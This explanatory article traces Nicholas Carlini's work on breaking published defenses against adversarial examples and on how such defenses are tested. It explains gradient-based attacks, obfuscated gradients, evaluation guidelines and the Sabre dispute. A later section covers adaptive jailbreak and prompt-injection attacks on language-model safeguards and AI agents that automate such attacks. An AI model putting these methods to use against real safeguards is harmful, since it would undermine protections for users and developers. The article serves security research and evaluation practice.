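# Nicholas Carlini's influence on how defenses in machine learning are tested

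## Why did early tests of defenses fail, and what did Carlini show?

Nicholas Carlini is a computer-security researcher who works on attacks against machine-learning systems. Carlini finished a doctorate under David Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, then joined Google Brain, which later merged into Google DeepMind. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced a move to the AI company Anthropic, initially for a year. Carlini was still there in February 2026, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

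Much of Carlini's reputation comes from breaking defenses, which are methods meant to keep a model working correctly when someone attacks it. Between 2016 and 2018, Carlini and Wagner, joined for the last paper by Anish Athalye of MIT, showed that many published defenses stopped only the attacks their designers had tried. The models were still about as easy to fool as before, but the designers' tests had not shown this.

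### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input and outputs a probability for each possible label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. The change can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner could make a classifier assign a photograph any label they chose by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

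Researchers measure how much an image has changed by counting the altered pixels, taking the ordinary Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, or finding the largest change to any single pixel. A change that stays within a cap on that last measure is called a max-norm perturbation, and a common cap is 0.031, about 8 brightness levels out of 256. The cap is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Most of the work below assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's design and weights. This assumption gives the attacker less of an advantage than it may seem to, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute model, find an image that fools it, and use the same image on the real target.

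The standard way to find adversarial examples borrows the machinery of training. In training, a program computes how the model's error changes with each weight, and nudges the weights to reduce the error. An attacker holds the weights still and nudges the pixels to increase it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the plain version of this, projected gradient descent, the usual choice. Each step is

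xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction (+1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is zero), and α is the step size. Π projects the result back to the nearest image the threat model allows. With a max-norm limit, this means clipping each pixel to its allowed range. For example, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and brightens by 0.010 a step reaches 0.530 after three steps. The fourth would take it to 0.540, so the attacker clips it to 0.531, the highest value the limit allows.

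The attacker repeats this until the label changes or the loss stops rising, often from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. An older method, the fast gradient sign attack, takes a single large step. Its inventors wanted to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) complained that people kept using it to test robustness, which it was never meant to do.

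All of these attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model keeps 90% accuracy against one attack, its robust accuracy is at most 90% and could be zero, because a better attack might succeed on every image. Early evaluators tended to treat this upper bound as the robust accuracy itself.

### Defensive distillation

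The clearest early case was defensive distillation, a defense from Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. It changes the network's last stage, the softmax, which turns raw scores (called logits) into probabilities. The defender divides the logits by a constant T, the "temperature", and a higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then uses its soft probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature. The defender then runs the second network at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels would prevent overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples might lie.

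Carlini and Wagner recount that distillation was reported to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Raising the temperature, T, also seemed to give more protection. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner worked out why. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. They measured the total size of the logits at 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At temperature 1 those huge values push the softmax to its extremes, so one label gets a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. The gradient becomes so small that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds it to zero. Several of the earlier attacks followed that gradient and simply had nowhere to go. (This does not account for everything.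 Dividing the logits by T again should have rescued the fast gradient sign attack, and it did not; Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.)

Their own attack looks for the smallest change δ that gives image x a chosen wrong label t. Stated directly, the requirement that the label be t is too jagged for gradient descent. So they replaced it with a smooth penalty f that drops to zero or below exactly when the model outputs t, and solved

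minimize ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes toward the wrong label. They compared seven candidate penalties, and the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between best and worst. The winner, slightly modified, was

f(x′) = max( (largest logit other than t's) − (t's logit), −κ )

This objective uses the logits, before the softmax, so its gradients don't vanish when the probabilities saturate. The number κ sets how confident the model's mistake has to be. At κ = 0, the target class t only has to score slightly higher than every other class.

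If the constant c is too small, the search barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If c is too large, the search puts too much weight on reaching the wrong label and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that still succeeds is usually about right. They located it by binary search, using twenty rounds of 10,000 gradient descent steps each. They built versions of the attack for all three measures of distance.

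Every earlier attack that Carlini and Wagner tried against distilled networks failed, but each of their own three attacks succeeded on 100% of images, the same rate as on undefended networks. The defense did force the attacks to change images slightly more. For a randomly chosen wrong label, the average Euclidean change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Although the CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, a change of 0.60 spread evenly over an image is only about a hundredth of the brightness range per color value. Temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of change required. Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They built high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one, and with the confidence parameter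 κ set to 40, all of them transferred.

Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, recalled that he and his co-author had planned to send the paper to a workshop because the attack seemed so simple, but tried the more prestigious Euro S&P conference when the deadlines shifted. Euro S&P rejected it. Reviewers found "no real insights" and "limited novelty", and an early reviewer thought it was not a computer-security paper. By 2022 it was, by Carlini's count, the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer-security conference. He attributed its success mostly to luck and timing.

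Carlini had a different criticism: "Our attack was too complicated." The special optimizer, the binary search and the trick for keeping pixels in range had each added about 5%, but together they made the attack slow and hard to understand. Plain gradient descent would have worked fine. He considered Mądry and colleagues' method "simpler, and as a result, better", and thought it deserved to become the standard on technical grounds, though having a name also helped. He still defended the basic choice to use gradient descent when others were designing clever special-purpose heuristics. Those heuristics could fool an undefended network but were very hard to adapt to a defended one.

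### Ten ways of detecting attacks

Because adversarial examples were so hard to classify correctly, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew the method but didn't have the trained detector, and one who was fully informed. Six of the ten did much worse than advertised even against the unaware attacker, and the fully informed attacker could evade all ten.

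One detector relied on the border of black pixels around MNIST digits, where typical attacks leave faint marks. The signal vanished on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. The best of the ten detectors ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and flagged inputs on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner first tried an adaptive attack, one designed against this particular defense by someone who knows how it works, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then rewrote the attack's loss to fool many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attack would have reached the wrong conclusion, even though that attack was adaptive. The detector did make attackers change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much, though the changes were still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner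 called it the only one of the ten "not completely broken".

### Obfuscated gradients

By early 2018 defenders had learned some of these lessons and were testing against strong iterative attacks, which several new defenses seemed to survive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They selected all nine papers that argued for robustness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model, but gave no mathematical proof. This excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only to resist attackers without such access.

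Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, which hid the signal that attacks follow but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. Other counts circulate, partly because the paper's conclusion combines the complete and partial breaks and reports seven of nine defenses circumvented.

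| Defense | What it does | Images | Robust accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighboring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
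| Random resizing and padding | Rescales and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Redraws the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for the nearest one a generator can make | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples made for an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

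The datasets and the permitted changes differ between rows, so the table is not a ranking. All but the last two defenses hid their gradients.

Hiding the gradient does not make a model robust, because attackers use the gradient only to search for images the model gets wrong. Whether such an image exists near the original depends on the model's outputs, and an attacker may find it another way. The designers of thermometer encoding reported results that showed this problem. Combined with adversarial training, their defense kept 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from a different model. Full knowledge of a model cannot make an attacker weaker, so the white-box attack must have been broken.

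A gradient-based attack can miss inputs that fool a classifier, as an example with one pixel shows. Suppose a defense rounds brightness to the nearest tenth before classifying, and the classifier gives the right label for 0.6 and the wrong one for 0.7. The pixel starts at 0.62, the attacker may move it by up to 0.05, and the loss rises by 4 for each unit of rounded brightness. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope at 0.62 is zero, and by the chain rule the attacker's gradient is 4 × 0 = 0. Projected gradient descent moves the pixel according to the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the pixel stays at 0.62 however long the attack runs. The defense appears perfectly robust in this test, even though the attacker could fool the classifier by moving the pixel to 0.66, which is within the limit and rounds to 0.7.

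Athalye and colleagues' fix is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the defended model unchanged, including the rounding, to get the output, and replaces the rounding step with a similar smooth function only when computing the gradient. Rounding changes a number very little, so the smooth function can simply return its input, which gives it a slope of 1. The gradient is now 4 × 1 = 4. Its sign is positive, so steps of 0.02 move the pixel to 0.64 and then 0.66. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so a real attack may need more steps. Using the smooth function to compute the output as well made the attack far weaker on one defense and useless on another.

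Randomness needs a different repair. If a defense resizes each image at random, the gradient from one run describes a model the attacker may never meet again. Expectation Over Transformation, a technique from earlier work by Athalye, attacks the average instead. Writing f for the classifier and r for a random transformation, it uses the fact that

∇E[ f(r(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(r(x)) ]

where E is the average over the random choices. In words, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate by running the model several times at each step. For stochastic activation pruning ten runs were enough. The designers of random resizing had considered an attack over many more of the random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible"; their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Averaging brought it to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted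 an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

Some defenses also hide gradients by running a long optimization loop on every input, which makes the gradients vanish or explode as they pass back through the loop. The first repair was enough to break PixelDefend, but Defense-GAN held up better. Athalye and colleagues could construct adversarial examples among the images its generator produces, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. But the real defense finds the nearest such image only approximately, and the resulting errors disrupted the adversarial examples. Because of this, their best working attack succeeded 45% of the time, and the paper counts Defense-GAN as partially broken.

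The paper won a best-paper award at ICML 2018, and its categories have since reached teaching material such as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Its count of broken defenses needs some qualification. It lists PixelDefend as completely broken, though PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy under attack. The designers of local intrinsic dimensionality had said it was not intended as a defense, though they argued that it was hard to evade. The image-rebuilding method might do better against an attacker who does not know exactly how it rebuilds. Even with these qualifications, the original evaluations were wrong to claim robustness to white-box attacks.

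In a talk at the same conference, Carlini compared the situation to a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Someone breaks it by shifting back 13, so the designer switches to 14 and announces that the known attack no longer works. Carlini estimated that the defenses in more than half of the roughly 200 papers then published could already stop attacks that did not adapt to them, so another such defense added nothing. The talk's advice grew into a longer set of guidelines in 2019, and a 2020 study applied the same scrutiny to thirteen newer defenses.

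Adversarial training held up in the 2018 study. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, and when Athalye and colleagues tried to lower that figure, they got 47%. Adding thermometer encoding reduced accuracy to 30%, because the combined model had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

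## What must a convincing test include, and do researchers comply?

By the end of 2018 researchers had broken many published defenses but had no agreed way to test new ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) tried to supply one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Several of the nine authors had built defenses themselves, including Mądry and Papernot. Carlini and Wagner had broken Papernot's defensive distillation three years earlier.

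### The 2019 guidelines

A designer must begin with a precise threat model. Without one, the defense's claims may be either impossible or trivial to disprove. For example, an attacker who may change anything could swap a picture of a cat for one of a dog. Carlini and colleagues borrowed Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. This allows a fresh random choice for every input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

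Attackers must also stay within the threat model. If a designer claims robustness only to changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance, someone who fools the model with a different kind of change has learned something useful but has not broken the defense.

Carlini and colleagues considered the test against adaptive attacks the most important section of any defense paper. People had tuned existing attacks against earlier defenses, so their failure against a new one is weak evidence that it works. The designer should ask why the defense stops known attacks and then build an attack that avoids the obstacle. The guidelines allow no credit for stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not making this purpose explicit, and asked people to stop citing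 the study to justify tests against unaware attackers.

Designers should also release their code and the exact trained model they tested, ideally with a one-line script that runs the whole defense on an input. This request grew out of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's work attacking the ICLR 2018 defenses, when they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them.

### Checking that the attack works

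An attack may fail because the defense is good or because the attack has a bug. The guidelines help testers tell these apart by listing relationships that must hold if the attacks work. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one. Permitting a larger change to the input should never lower the success rate. A white-box attack should do at least as well as an attack that uses no gradients, and if it does worse, the defense is probably hiding its gradients. If doubling the number of steps finds more adversarial examples, the tester stopped too early.

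One check needs only arithmetic. Pixel values in MNIST run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the threat model lets each pixel change by up to 0.5, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn any digit into the same solid gray square. The classifier has to give that square some label, say 3, which is wrong for every image of another digit. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies all its permitted versions correctly, so only the 3s can still count. With ten equally common digits, robust accuracy is at most 10%, the same as random guessing. (MNIST's test set has slightly more 1s than any other digit, so the exact ceiling there is about 11%.) A designer who measures 40% at this setting has used a faulty attack, because it failed to find the gray square.

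Testers also have to combine their attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 0%.

Carlini and colleagues used the first item of their checklist to warn readers against following it mindlessly. They called the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could pass every item, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not satisfy them all.

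### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Defense designers started running adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. For 2017 and 2018 they cite Carlini's earlier attack papers, which covered only ten detectors and nine ICLR defenses, so the figures are rough, but the upward trend is hard to doubt.

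Florian Tramèr, then at Stanford, worked with Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry to find out whether the newer tests were sound. They chose thirteen defenses recently accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. If two defenses shared an idea or looked likely to fail in the same way, the group kept only one. They reported results for every defense they had initially selected.

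They circumvented all thirteen, each within the threat model its designers had chosen, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a model without the defense. They contacted the designers before submitting the paper, and in all but one case the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked. (The designers of the remaining defense did not reply.)

Almost all of the thirteen original papers included an adaptive attack, but the designers had often reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defense, without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They started as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when that didn't work, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack fails.

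Some designers also chose a loss that did not track the attack's success, so even a search that found its highest value could have failed to fool the model. For example, if a defense combines a classifier with a detector, and each has a score that is positive when the attacker gets past it, the obvious loss is the sum of the two scores. An image that scores +10 on the classifier and −1 on the detector has a sum of 9, but the detector catches it. An image that scores +1 on both gets through, with a sum of only 2. Maximizing the sum therefore favors the image that fails. If the attacker instead uses the smaller of the two scores as the loss, the first image gets −1 and the second gets +1, and the loss is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

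The group released code for all its attacks, and had obtained code for every defense, either publicly or on request. But released code is often hard to run later. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) chose 211 varied defense papers with public code and could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' effort. Most failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, and the researchers did not take them as evidence that the papers were wrong. Still, a designer can follow the rule on releasing code and leave later testers with little they can use.

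### Standard tests

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the test wrong. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each defense. To make testing depend less on the tester's skill, they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve them when progress slows. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, called Square Attack, uses no gradients.

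One of the gradient attacks uses a new loss,

−( z_y − largest other logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the correct label's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Inflating the logits, as defensive distillation did, does not change this ratio or hide its gradient. If the logits are 9, 6 and 3, and the first belongs to the correct label, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. If a defense multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is −300/600, which is still −0.5.

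Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack.

A standard test also let researchers rank defenses. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that grew to more than 120 evaluations. By 2021 its best CIFAR-10 model, trained with extra data, kept 66.56% accuracy under a max-norm limit of 8/255. The top entries were still variants of adversarial training. However, the leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, use random components or run an optimization loop on each input. These features often produce obfuscated gradients, and Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that handled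 them reliably.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that meets these conditions. K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, sets all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero. Small changes to the input change which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and gradients are of little use. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reached 7.40% just by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of AutoAttack's one. They had noticed that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was beating the white-box attacks, which the 2019 guidelines list as a warning sign. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this happens, and the leaderboard accepts results from adaptive attacks alongside the standard score.

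A designer can also tune a defense to survive AutoAttack specifically, as others did with earlier attacks. The leaderboard covers only a few kinds of change to an image, so Croce and colleagues warned that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows the value and limits of a checklist. The researchers trained a second network to produce the adversarial examples for adversarial training. They included a "robustness checklist" in an appendix, and several of their tests match items in the 2019 guidelines. They tried 100,000 random changes per image, plotted accuracy against the size of the change, and lengthened the attack from 20 steps to 100. On CIFAR-10, the longer attack reduced the accuracy of their best version of standard adversarial training from 54.32% to 52.12%, which is plausible. But they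 also used a second network with a different training method and reported 73.46% accuracy against the strongest attack in their main results. That would have beaten RobustBench's best model a year later by about seven percentage points, without extra data, which suggests that the attacks were too weak. They promised to release code once a venue accepted the paper.

RobustBench is still the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist and uses AutoAttack to put it into practice. AutoAttack is reasonable for comparing models, but the checklist also includes adaptive attacks, which a fixed set of attacks cannot provide for a new defense.

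### Language models

Much of the research on attacks has since moved to language models. It focuses mostly on jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do what its developer forbids, and prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads make it act against its user's wishes. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses against these attacks. The designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

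They found that designers mostly relied on static tests, which reuse a fixed set of old attacks, or on general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defense. They thought practice had become worse than a decade earlier. They gave no count to support this, and according to Tramèr and colleagues' figures, hardly anyone ran adaptive attacks on image defenses in 2017 either. But even weak tests of image defenses usually involved computing new adversarial examples for the model being tested, which a tester who reuses a list of old prompts doesn't do.

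Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all. A company therefore cannot use their success rates to judge how much harder a defense makes an attack.

Carelessness is only part of the explanation. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), which Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote, argues that the problems have become harder. A wrong label on a photograph is easy to recognize, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Attackers on language models usually face no cap on how much they may change the input, so there is no equivalent of the gray square. Testers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that judge makes mistakes. A designer could also build the same judge into the defense and block everything it classifies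 as harmful, which would guarantee a perfect score. Results are also harder to reproduce because companies update their models without announcing it, so a later tester may be attacking a different system.

The demand for adaptive attacks has nevertheless reached recent work on language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detecting misuse of Google's models, accepts Nasr and colleagues' finding that adaptive attacks can bypass most existing safeguards. *APEX* (2026) presents a defense for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) and reports that adaptive attacks had a 0% success rate on two benchmarks. Its designers also tried an automated attack on another benchmark, but left it out of their main adaptive results because it did little better than the original attacks. They disclosed this and said that a broader test would need stronger attacks.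 The 2019 guidelines treat a weak attack as a reason to look for a better one, so whether *APEX* is robust in that setting remains open.

Outside testers have also begun to measure the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research organization FAR.AI published in July 2026, compares the safeguards on four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks the testers tried, but the testers broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A company can learn more about an attacker's effort from these figures than from a success rate alone, though a model that withstood these attacks may still fail against a tester with more money or better ideas.

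### Can a machine do the adapting?

Good adaptive tests take skilled labor. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defenses. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues tested a version of that claim by giving AI agents the code for 51 real implementations of image defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defense, the agent had to alter 1,000 images within a set limit. The attack succeeded if accuracy fell below half its original level.

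In March 2025, the agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only about 13% of the real defenses. An agent using a newer model did better on the real defenses but worse on the exercises. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added higher scores to the version of the paper they presented at ICML that July.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
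| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The agents had the most trouble before any attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and successfully attacked 11. No model in the March version broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. These are largely programming problems caused by messy old code, and coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

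In *Claudini* (2026), agents design general attack methods for language models, test them and use the results to improve the next version, all without human intervention. Their methods beat more than 30 existing ones, and some also worked on models the agents had not used in developing them. The paper argues that this kind of automated search should be the minimum standard for testing a defense.

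The results weaken the 2020 claim, but most of the reasoning behind it still holds. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed recipe suits every defense, but an agent that reads the code and revises its attack is not following one. *Claudini* produced strong general methods, which may still miss a weakness peculiar to one defense. Most of its gains came from recombining and tuning known attacks, and new ideas were rare. Agents that started with a single older method did much worse than agents with the full library, even though both had internet access, so for now automated testing depends heavily on attacks that people have already published.

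## How do Carlini and collaborators check published work?

By his own count, Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones by May 2024. Attack papers usually presented only the final attack and left out how the attacker had developed it from the defense's paper. Tramèr and colleagues thought this was partly why defense designers kept reusing old attacks without changing them. So for the thirteen defenses they examined, they wrote up the whole process in the order it happened, starting with their first guesses.

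### From reading to breaking

Carlini and his collaborators first read each paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, regardless of its test results. The quickest clue is an impossible number, such as a model scoring above 10% on MNIST when the attacker is allowed to turn every digit gray. In that case the test is faulty, and the defense is probably easy to break. They then read the code, where they found further possible weaknesses.

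In 2018, before trying stronger attacks, Athalye and colleagues checked that each defense was running properly by reproducing its original result against the original, weak attack. Without this step, a low score might only mean that the attackers had set the defense up badly.

The attackers then choose a loss and a method for optimizing it, look at what went wrong and try again. Complicated defenses often depend on only one or two of their parts, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for those parts and attacked them directly. Against several defenses that try to detect adversarial examples, they changed the goal of the attack. They picked an ordinary photograph from another class and altered the target image until the network's internal activations matched those of the photograph. A detector that inspects those activations then has little evidence of an attack, because they look like those of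 a normal image.

Before submitting the 2020 paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers and offered them code or adversarial examples so that they could check the results themselves. The designers had reason to look for mistakes, so their agreement in all but one case is good evidence that the attacks were sound. Tramèr and colleagues claimed only to have shown that the tests were inadequate, and they allowed that some of the underlying ideas might still improve robustness.

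Finally, Carlini and his collaborators publish the attack with its code. On a backup slide for the 2018 talk, they ask "Did we get it right?" and acknowledge that they might not have, but point out that the code is public.

Attackers also make mistakes. In 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, published an attack on a defense that combines a model's judgments at several image resolutions. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the attack code let pixels change by up to 160/255, twenty times the limit of 8/255. With the limit enforced, the defense kept some robustness. An attack that exceeds the limit this far is as misleading as a designer's weak test of their own defense, and people can find either error only if they can inspect the code.

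### The Sabre case

The exchange between attacker and designer went much less smoothly with Sabre, a defense that filters an image's frequencies and then reconstructs the image. IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference, accepted Diallo and Patras's *Sabre* (2024) for its meeting that May.

In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) began with the accuracies that Diallo and Patras had reported for their defense. They reported over 60% on MNIST at a max-norm limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image solid gray, so accuracy much above 10% is impossible. They also reported 83% accuracy with no attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that their defense removes noise from its inputs, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that an attacker could then hold the model to 83% by leaving the images alone, so their attacks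 were less effective than no attack.

A single line in the test code made Sabre look more robust than it was. The test used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which supplies an approximate gradient for steps, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient of their own. Sabre's filtering evidently did have a useful gradient, and the approximation replaced it. When Carlini removed the approximation, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

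Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and released a new version. It contained a component that the paper had never described. They said that the component was not fundamental to the method and that they had left it out of the paper for lack of space. Carlini did not object to ordinary bugs, especially in code tidied up for release, but he thought that if the defense needed the component to be secure, the paper should have described it.

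The new component rounded each pixel, using a formula that made the rounding coarser when the attacker was allowed larger changes. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the formula gives rounding to the nearest tenth, as in the earlier one-pixel example. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, it gives rounding to the nearest whole number, so every pixel becomes black or white. This time the test needed the substitute gradient but didn't have it. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defense a second time.

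The designers then said that this repair was incomplete too, and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini asked for a description of the change, code, or a pointer to where the paper explained it. He sent six emails over six weeks and received none of these. He then appealed to the conference's program chairs, but that produced nothing new either. On May 6, two weeks before the conference, he published the post.

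Later that month Diallo and Patras sent updated code, with about 300 lines changed. Carlini disabled one line and broke the defense again. He added a description of this third break to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), his technical paper on the case.

The designers' conduct is hard to judge because most of their side of the story comes from Carlini's account. They answered the first two attacks and eventually supplied the code, and a delay of several weeks could have many innocent causes. The technical result is much less open to dispute, because Carlini printed the first two one-line changes in full and anyone with the repository could try them.

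The post also criticized a defense from the previous year's IEEE S&P, whose designers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 1 can already turn any image into any other.

Carlini admitted that several people he respected had tried to talk him out of the post and that there might have been a more productive way to raise the problem. He felt bad about criticizing volunteer reviewers but thought they had to be able to do the job correctly.

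He was also surprised that he still had to do this work himself, since by then hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could do it. So he made a standing offer to buy dinner for anyone who sends him a working attack on a defense against adversarial examples before he has posted his own. The defense must have been accepted at one of the four top security conferences, and he will buy the dinner at the next conference they both attend. He excluded machine-learning conferences because they accept too many papers on such defenses.

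An attack that takes one line brings little prestige. The opening clip of *The Adversarial Mind*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Carlini, gives a reason to publish such attacks anyway: the people who know how easy they are don't usually write papers about it, so everyone else keeps thinking the defenses work.

### Why do reviewers accept broken defenses?

Carlini (2020) had tried to explain the problem four years earlier in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*. He wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably", but after two months of breaking the thirteen defenses he was no longer sure. Most of the designers had at least tried adaptive attacks, but the defenses were failing in the same way as before. They mostly made gradient descent difficult, though the designers had often argued at length that they did not.

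He partly blamed the difficulty of testing. People who come from machine learning are used to measuring average performance on a fixed dataset, and thinking like an attacker takes practice.

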